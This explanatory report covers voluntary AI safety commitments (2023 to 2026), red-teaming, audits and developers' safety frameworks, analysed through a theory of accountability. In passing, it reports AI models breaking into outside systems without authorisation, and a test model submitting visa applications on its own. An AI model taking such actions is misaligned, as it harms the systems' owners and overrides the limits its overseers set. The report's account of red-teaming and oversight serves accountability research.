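# Voluntary AI safety commitments by major developers and the role of red-teaming in accountability

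## What is a voluntary safety commitment, and what would make a developer accountable?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises about safety practices that companies developing advanced AI make without being legally required to. Several companies made an early joint set of promises to the White House in July 2023. Six US companies signed the most recent set, the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Most such commitments include some form of adversarial or outside testing. The best-known form is red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and try to make a system fail or cause harm. Whether such testing makes a company accountable depends on who sees the results and what they can do about them.

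The promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and plan a journey, whereas a narrow system might only play chess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, as better models appear. Developers are the companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which has absorbed Elon Musk's xAI). A bank that only builds a product on one of their models is not a developer in this sense.

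The commitments address three main kinds of harm. People may use a model to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, a model may act against its instructions, and thieves may steal a model and run it without its safeguards.

### Promises, contracts, standards and laws

The standard example of a voluntary commitment is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023). In it, participating companies promised internal and external red-teaming of their new models, among other things. They intended the promises to hold until regulation covered substantially the same issues. No law obliged them to take part. The document sets no penalty for a company that stops complying and has no provision for anyone to check compliance.

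Unlike a voluntary commitment, a contract lets a particular party go to court over it. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers let outside testers work with non-public information, they typically do so under contracts written for the occasion, and the public rarely sees the terms. Such a contract may protect the developer's secrets and secure the tester's fee, but it ordinarily gives the public no rights, even when it concerns public safety.

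An industry standard is a shared written description of good practice. The 2023 signatories gave the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST (the US government's standards institute) as an example of the standards they would help develop and adopt. A standard obliges a company to act only when a contract, a statute or a promise refers to it. Even without that obligation, outsiders can compare a company's practices with the standard, which is more exact than the word "safe".

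A legal duty applies whether or not the company agreed to it, and a court can enforce it. For example, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball (2026) reports that plaintiffs in a class action accuse OpenAI of violating California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act through a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is not a sufficient defence. They can bring this suit whether or not OpenAI had promised to stay out of other companies' computers.

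A voluntary commitment can later become a legal requirement. For example, the White House Accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Besides joint promises, developers make individual ones in safety frameworks, which are their published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for policymakers, these frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. For instance, a framework might require that, once a model can give a beginner real help towards a biological weapon, the developer guard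 the model's files more tightly and block such requests before release. A model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays within acceptable limits, because the threshold concerns only what the model can do, and the harm also depends on who gets access and whether the safeguards work.

When developers release a model, they publish a system card that describes their tests, the model's limits and its safeguards. Many people still call this document a "model card", its older name.

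### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Most political speech uses the word as vague praise, but Bovens wanted a definition that would let someone check whether accountability exists. He was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of serious accountability deficits. An arrangement that lacks any of these parts may still involve openness or good intentions, but Bovens would not call it accountability.

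The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum is the specific person or body that receives the account, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Publishing information to the world at large is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Bovens therefore treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not the same thing.

Bovens allows that the obligation to explain may be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so a voluntary commitment can support accountability in principle. But he also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to give any account it likes. Voluntary promises are fragile on this point, because a company that can rewrite its promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient is under only a weak obligation.

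Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the last part, consequences. Some thought that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens sided with those who require that sanctions at least be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He reads "consequences" broadly, to include fines and ruined reputations, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failure and recommend a remedy, while parliament has the power to press for it. Bovens calls this arrangement "diagonal" accountability. He calls it "horizontal" accountability when the actor voluntarily gives its account to people with no formal power over it, but he doubts that such arrangements always amount to full accountability, because judgement and sanctions are often lacking. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement,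 keeps the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequences.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, but his definition also fits private companies because it does not require the actor to hold public office. His three reasons for valuing accountability do not all apply equally well. One is democratic control, which runs from voters to parliament to ministers to officials, a chain that does not include AI companies. The other two, checking concentrated power and making organisations learn from their failures, seem to apply to a large company about as well as to a ministry.

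### One promise, taken apart

The promise "we will have outsiders test the model before release" makes both the actor (the developer) and the conduct identifiable. Within the company, one team may arrange the tests while another decides on the release, which is an instance of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the organisation to account as a whole. But the promise specifies no forum, and the developer can keep the promise without telling anyone what the tests found or why it released the model anyway.

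Suppose the testers report only to the developer, under a confidentiality agreement. The developer has kept its promise as written, and may have made the model safer, because its engineers can fix what the testers found. But no outsider can ask about the results or judge the decision to release, and a bad result has only the consequences the developer chooses. The testers are not a forum in this case, because the developer alone decides what to make of their findings.

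If the developer publishes the results in its system card, it becomes partly accountable. Readers can judge the results, and a journalist or large customer may ask questions that the company feels it must answer. But nobody is entitled to demand details that the developer left out, and the only consequences are whatever bad publicity or lost sales may follow.

A fuller promise would name the testers and specify how long they will have. It would let them publish without the developer's approval, state which findings would delay the release, and give some body the power to enforce the delay. Each of these additions removes a decision that the shorter promise leaves to the developer.

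The White House Accord shows how hard it can be to identify the forum. Each signatory is to hire an external auditor and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The committee can question executives, but it is part of the company it would be holding to account. President Donald Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he told reporters of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other". This last idea fits Bovens's category of mutual accountability between bodies of equal standing, but it would work only if the rivals could see one another's results.

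Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism at the signing. The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the administration's AI task force has since met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. These commitments do not by themselves settle what happens to a company whose auditor finds against it.

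### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming is one kind. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA and treats red-teaming as part of the wider work of testing and validating AI systems. An audit is broader than an evaluation because a qualified outsider checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, with test results as only part of the evidence.

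| | Object of the examination | Who carries it out | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | A model or system under deliberate attack | The developer's staff, hired specialists, government testers or outside researchers | A particular failure can happen; if the search finds none, common failures of that kind are less likely |
| Evaluation | A chosen ability or tendency of a model | The same range of people, often with automated tests | How the model performs on these tasks under these conditions |
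| Audit | A developer's claims and practices, including its security, records and decisions | A qualified outside body with access to non-public information | Whether a claim is true or a practice meets the standard, with a stated degree of confidence |

In a test for biological weapons risk, for example, a red team tries to trick the model into giving instructions it should refuse. Another evaluation might measure whether beginners plan laboratory work better with the model than without it. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised in its safety framework, and whether the executives who approved the release had seen the results.

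In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a clean result on a modestly sized benchmark can be good evidence against frequent harms, but that no passive benchmark of feasible size can provide such evidence for harms below a certain rate. These rare harms include the catastrophic ones that worry governments most.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning from older literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may reduce what people share about vulnerabilities. This is probably because red teams work better when a system's builders point out its weak spots, and few builders will do so if they expect to be graded.

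The term "audit" has no settled meaning. Staufer, Yang and colleagues use "model audit" for an organisation's formal evaluation of a model, and distinguish it from an audit of governance or of an application. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts internal reviews as audits. A company that announces an audit may therefore mean that its own staff tested a single model.

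The value of even a thorough outside audit depends on the standard it uses. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim, but the public would learn almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess companies against the law and good industry practice as well as the companies' own claims.

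An outside tester is independent only if its access, pay and right to publish do not depend on pleasing the developer, and a firm that hopes for another contract next year may fail that test. Researchers without a contract can break the developer's terms of use by probing a public model for failures, and may lose their accounts or be sued. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects these researchers from both if they act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues recommend making this protection conditional on auditors following established good practice, and they want it written so that it leaves no gap in liability.

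## What have developers promised governments?

Developers have made three main sets of joint promises to governments: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord of September 2026. The G7 governments also wrote a code of conduct in 2023, and several developers contributed to a set of principles launched at Buckingham Palace in December 2026. These texts are short, so which models they cover and who does the testing can depend on a few words.

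### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration announced the first set of voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, with seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen. Elon Musk's xAI, which he had announced days before the first seven signed, never joined.

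The companies made eight promises:

1. to put new models through internal and external red-teaming, covering misuse, risks to society and national security;
2. to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. to invest in security against hackers and disloyal staff, so that nobody steals unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it);
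4. to give outsiders a reason to find and report weaknesses, for example through bounties or prizes;
5. to develop watermarks or other means of telling whether AI made a sound recording or an image;
6. to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
7. to give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges.

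The red-teaming promise is the most detailed. For every major public release in scope, the companies promised a specialised testing regime that would draw on independent experts. They would test whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, and whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws. They would also test what it can do with tools (including controlling physical equipment), whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates.

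Companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model. The report should describe the safety evaluations and give the results of the adversarial tests the company used to judge whether the model was fit to release. A company could withhold findings on dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped plan a poison attack would itself be dangerous, but each company decides when it applies.

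The companies did not specify how test results would affect a release. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had not promised to brief senior staff on red-team results before deciding to release a model, or said which version of it outsiders would see. A model can change a good deal in the last weeks of training, so a clean result on an earlier version may not hold for the released one. The White House's summary said that testing would come before release, but the detailed text only ties it to major public releases, which is a little looser.

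Ee and O'Brien found other gaps. The companies promised to release model weights only when they intended to, but didn't say how they would decide. Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant to do so. The watermarking promise covered sound and images but not text. Progress on information sharing was quick. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among its founders.

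#### Which models the promises covered

Where the July promises mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies therefore did not promise to red-team the products they were already selling.

It is also unclear whether the "current" frontier means the frontier of July 2023 or one that moves as models improve. The fixed reading covers almost every large model since then. If the frontier moves, a developer has not promised to red-team a new model that is slightly weaker than a rival's best. The list of examples favours the fixed reading, but the text does not settle the question.

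The September signatories' promises instead covered any generative model more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced one. This change made sense because a firm such as Adobe or Salesforce might never build anything stronger than GPT-4, and so might never have had to test a model under the July wording. But it also meant that similar models could fall under different rules. Cohere had promised to red-team any model that improved on its own best, even if it was weaker than GPT-4, while Inflection, which signed in July, had made no such promise for an equally strong model.

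The text does not tie the commitments to one administration, so under their own terms they did not lapse when President Biden left office. Nobody is assigned to check compliance, so outsiders scoring the companies have had to rely mainly on the companies' public reports.

### The G7 code and the Seoul commitments

On 30 October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, under the Hiroshima Process. The governments wrote its eleven actions for companies to follow, but companies did not sign it. Under its testing clause, developers should use both internal and independent external testing, before and after release, with red-teaming as one of several methods. They should also publish the results of the red-teaming they used to decide that a system was ready to leave development. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report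 voluntarily on their practice through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

The Seoul commitments went further, because they dealt with what a developer would do after a bad result. Sixteen companies made them to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral from France; Naver and Samsung from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, including Nvidia but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers.

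These promises cover highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. Their scope is wider than that of the July 2023 promises because it includes models that only match the most advanced ones.

#### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer adequately reduced it. A company could define a threshold by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Companies also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and seek some input from their home governments and other trusted parties.

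The company then had to assess its models against the thresholds and say how it would keep the risk below them. It could continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a developer's threshold is a model that can give a novice serious help to make a nerve agent, and tests show that a new model can do this. The developer might train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that blocks them, and have a red team try to get past both. If the red team fails and the developer judges the remaining risk to be low enough, it may release the model. If the red team keeps succeeding whatever the engineers try, the developer has promised to stop.

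No other joint commitment contains such a clear promise to hold a model back, and it may well be the most demanding promise developers have made to governments. But the developer itself chooses the threshold, measures the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A government could object that a company's threshold was far too high, but the company would not break its promise by carrying on.

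The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they published the change and their reasons. Some freedom was sensible in 2024, when nobody had much experience of setting thresholds, but it also made it easier for a company to loosen a threshold just as its models approached it. Critics can at least examine the reasons the company must publish.

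#### Outside assessors and transparency

The Seoul signatories restated the 2023 promises, including internal and external red-teaming, in nearly the same words and affirmed them as current best practice. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" when assessing risk. These might come from independent evaluators, the company's home government, or other bodies the government thought suitable.

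Under a separate clause on public disclosure, each company is to explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess its models, judge whether its framework is adequate and check whether it follows that framework. Because of the words "if at all", a company can keep this promise by stating that no outsider is involved. But the clause does separate three jobs that people tend to lump together as "external testing". A tester who has tried to break a model may not know whether the company's thresholds are sensible or whether its managers followed their own procedure.

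The companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate. A government could thus become a forum in Bovens's sense, able to question a company about material the public cannot see, but the text gives it no right to that material and no power to act on it.

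The Seoul text uses the word "accountable" in one heading, under which developers promise to maintain internal governance and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. These steps help with Bovens's problem of many hands because they make clear who in the company was responsible for a decision, but they do not give anyone outside the company a way to judge that decision.

### The White House Accord of 2026

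The White House Accord contains fewer promises, mostly about how companies organise their own oversight. It is under 400 words long and has four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump signed it.

The accord began when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and then circulated a draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Two people familiar with the White House meeting said that administration officials and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also helped shape the text. Companies often help draft the rules they must follow, and their engineers know things about their systems that officials do not. But a company that writes its own obligations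 has little reason to include any it expects to find hard to meet.

#### Four layers of control

The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text.

In the innermost layer, internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are (roughly, whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into other systems "in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects that wording to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

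An internal team then checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check the same things. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

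Large companies commonly control their finances in a similar way. Managers run the controls, an internal team and an outside firm each test them, and all three report to the directors. Under the 2023 promises, a red team could find a serious flaw and have nobody senior to tell. The accord improves on this by providing a way to report problems to the board that does not depend on the managers responsible for the product.

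Auditing works less well when nobody has agreed what the controls should achieve. Outside financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. The accord's auditor has to determine whether controls are "operating as intended", which most naturally means as the company intends. If a company's only control against chemical weapons is a filter for a short list of words, and the filter catches those words every time, the auditor could correctly report that the control is operating as intended, but that report would not make the public any safer. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and a demanding shared standard would largely remove this problem.

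Mascellino's account of the accord includes no definition of a frontier model. The text refers to companies that train and deploy such models, and the meaning is probably clear enough to the six signatories. The omission would matter more if one of them argued that a cheaper or older model did not count.

The accord created no new legal requirements and, Stan reports, set no penalties or timeline. Several signatories spoke of it as unfinished, including Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who both called it "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, was more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised to.

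#### Who did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies missing from the accord. Stan reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies signed earlier commitments in July 2023 and at Seoul, so their promises on red-teaming and thresholds still stand, but they have not promised to hire an outside auditor or set up the board committee.

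All six signatories are American. They do not include Apple, IBM, Cohere or Mistral, or any Chinese company. The group is less international than the one in Seoul, where companies from several continents accepted the same text. A narrower group can probably agree on more, and these six include the companies behind many of the most capable models, but models from other companies can do just as much harm.

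#### The task force and its deadlines

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force later supplied some of what the accord left out. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

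Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it was unclear what would give it authority over a company that ignored the warning.

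On 3 December 2026 the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has an auditor and should get a yes or no. But Stan's December report says the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so no one can check their progress against a date. The order is slightly odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards for the controls are due. This may be harmless, or even useful if the auditors comment on the standards while the companies are still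 writing them.

Reports disagree about how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the underlying accord nonbinding, and Stan's report describes the pledges as still voluntary. "Voluntary" seems the better word, since there is no known consequence for missing a deadline.

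#### Testing before release

The US government also has voluntary arrangements with developers outside the accord. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In August the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, and the meeting produced a further voluntary framework. The government has kept that framework private, which has annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

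These arrangements fill an important gap, because the accord's four layers do not require outside testing before a model is released. A government tester also has less reason than a hired firm to please the developer. But the public can hardly judge whether companies are following a framework it cannot read.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are the newest and least specific of these texts. King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks that led to the ten principles. The foundation published them on 4 December 2026. According to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they call for human accountability, "prudence at the frontier" and a fair sharing of the benefits and burdens of AI, but do not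 aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

It is unclear whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation says only that people from those companies and from Amazon contributed, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. A company that helped write a principle may be under some pressure to follow it, but that is a weaker commitment than a promise made in its own name.

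### The testing clauses compared

| Text | Internal or external testing | Before or after release | Results published | Who picks the outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Both, through red-teaming | For each major public release; before it, according to the White House's summary | Yes, unless publishing would be irresponsible | Not stated |
| G7 code, 2023 | Both, with red-teaming as one method | Before and after | Yes, in transparency reports | Not stated |
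| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Both, with outside evaluations considered "as appropriate" | Before release, and before and during training where appropriate | In part, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | Not stated, though governments may suggest suitable bodies |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls and checking team, plus an external auditor or evaluator | Internal monitoring in training and deployment; no timing reported for the outside check | No promise reported; findings go to a board committee | The developer, which hires the auditor |
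| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No testing duty reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The biggest change between 2023 and 2026 is that the companies moved from promising to let outsiders attack their models to promising to let an outsider check their controls. The newer promise is closer to an audit than to red-teaming. An audit can catch a skipped test, but an auditor who only reads procedures might not notice that the model is easy to trick. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire a firm that does both, but the December deadlines mention only an auditor.

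The focus of testing has also changed. The 2023 red-teaming list was mostly about people misusing a model, although it included self-copying. The accord puts the model's own conduct alongside misuse, which is understandable after a summer in which models broke into real companies' systems. Monitoring during training and deployment suits this risk better than a single test at release, because a model that works as an agent for weeks may do things no tester thought to try.

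The joint promises on publication have become weaker. The 2023 signatories promised to publish the results of adversarial testing. Under the accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the committee has no reported duty to pass the findings on. The earlier promise still binds Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, at least morally, but xAI never made it. Directors need frank reports, and auditors may be more candid if they know competitors will not read them. Publishing only a short summary would address much of that concern, but the accord does not provide for one.

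The companies do not say in any of the texts what makes a tester independent. They do not say how long a tester will have, whether it will see the final version of the model, or whether it may work with the safeguards turned off, which can show what the model would do if someone got past them. They also do not give the tester a right to publish. Two companies could therefore both claim to have used an independent tester even if one gave a university team six weeks and full access and the other gave a consultant an afternoon with the public product.

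Only the Seoul text connects a test result to a decision not to release, and the developer judges that result. Under the accord, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems auditors find, but the accord sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to delay releases until they are fixed. If an auditor reported in February that a company's safeguards against chemical weapons did not work, the company could still release a stronger model in March, before fixing them.

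## What do developers' own safety frameworks commit them to?

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks but left each developer to decide most of the contents. A developer's own framework is therefore a much better guide than a joint promise to what it intends to do when a test goes badly. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and was the first to propose such policies.

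### From a named risk to a release

Under the if-then commitments that make up most frameworks, a developer goes through roughly six steps:

1. It names a severe risk and works out how a model could contribute to it.
2. It sets a capability threshold for that risk.
3. It tests its models to see whether any has reached the threshold or is close to it.
4. If one has, it applies the safeguards it has listed for that threshold, which usually cover both misuse and theft of the model.
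5. Senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model, or to go on training it.
6. The company publishes an account of the tests, the safeguards and the decision.

The company writes this down early so that it chooses its response before it has a finished model and a launch date. A manager who had to set the rule in the week of a launch would be under great pressure to make it lenient.

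Red teams can help during capability testing by trying to get the most dangerous work they can out of a model, because too little effort will make the model look less capable than it is. Once safeguards are in place, red teams can help by trying to get past them.

In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that commitment, the other commitments can fail, because a company that tests carelessly may never find that a model has crossed a threshold.

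### A weapons threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four capability thresholds, the simplest of which covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe.

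Anthropic does not fix its tests for biological risk in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how the company tested an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

If the novices do far better with a new model than without it, Anthropic must protect that model at least as well as its existing ones. The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, might get exemptions. Red teams keep testing whether people can trick the classifiers, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses in them. Security controls make the model's weights harder to steal.

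Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The company explains its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. If the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

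Much depends on how assessors interpret "significantly". If a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in two hundred, one assessor might call that a fivefold increase and another might call it negligible. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail which tests will settle such questions. This is probably true of the whole field, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion at the point where its if-then commitment is supposed to bind it.

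### Five frameworks compared

The leading American developers cover overlapping risks in their frameworks but differ in when they would hold a model back. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI entries below describe the versions METR compared in December 2025.

| Framework | Severe risks covered | When the developer would hold a model back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | In two situations that depend on what rivals are doing |
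| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | No release at the "High" threshold without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment | Conditions for halting both release and development |
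| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Stops development if it cannot mitigate a "critical" risk |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use (including weapons and cyberattacks), loss of control | Conditions for halting release but not development |

None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about cyberattacks, which is surprising for a company whose models broke into outside systems in 2026. The 2025 version of its framework covered cyber operations as an area of concern. xAI relies more than most developers on numerical benchmarks, which outsiders can check more easily than words like "significantly". But in xAI's framework, METR found neither a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities nor a schedule for testing, and xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds.

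Frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These baselines are fixed, so a model that gives dangerous help counts as dangerous even if other models already give the same help. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which seems to mean that a model could fall below Meta's threshold because a competitor had already released something just as harmful.

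#### Who decides, who checks and who can change the text

At each of these companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee then makes the decision, which the board can reverse. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide, and at Meta, a leadership team does.

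Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The two officers can decide alone except when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve.

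Anthropic also makes the most specific promise about outside review. It must get a full review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly unredacted report, has about 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. A separate outside firm is to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

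This comes fairly close to an audit, but the reviewer can only publish an opinion, not delay a model, and its review may arrive after the release. OpenAI makes a weaker promise to bring in outside evaluators or have outsiders attack its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Google DeepMind and Meta likewise use outside experts at their own discretion.

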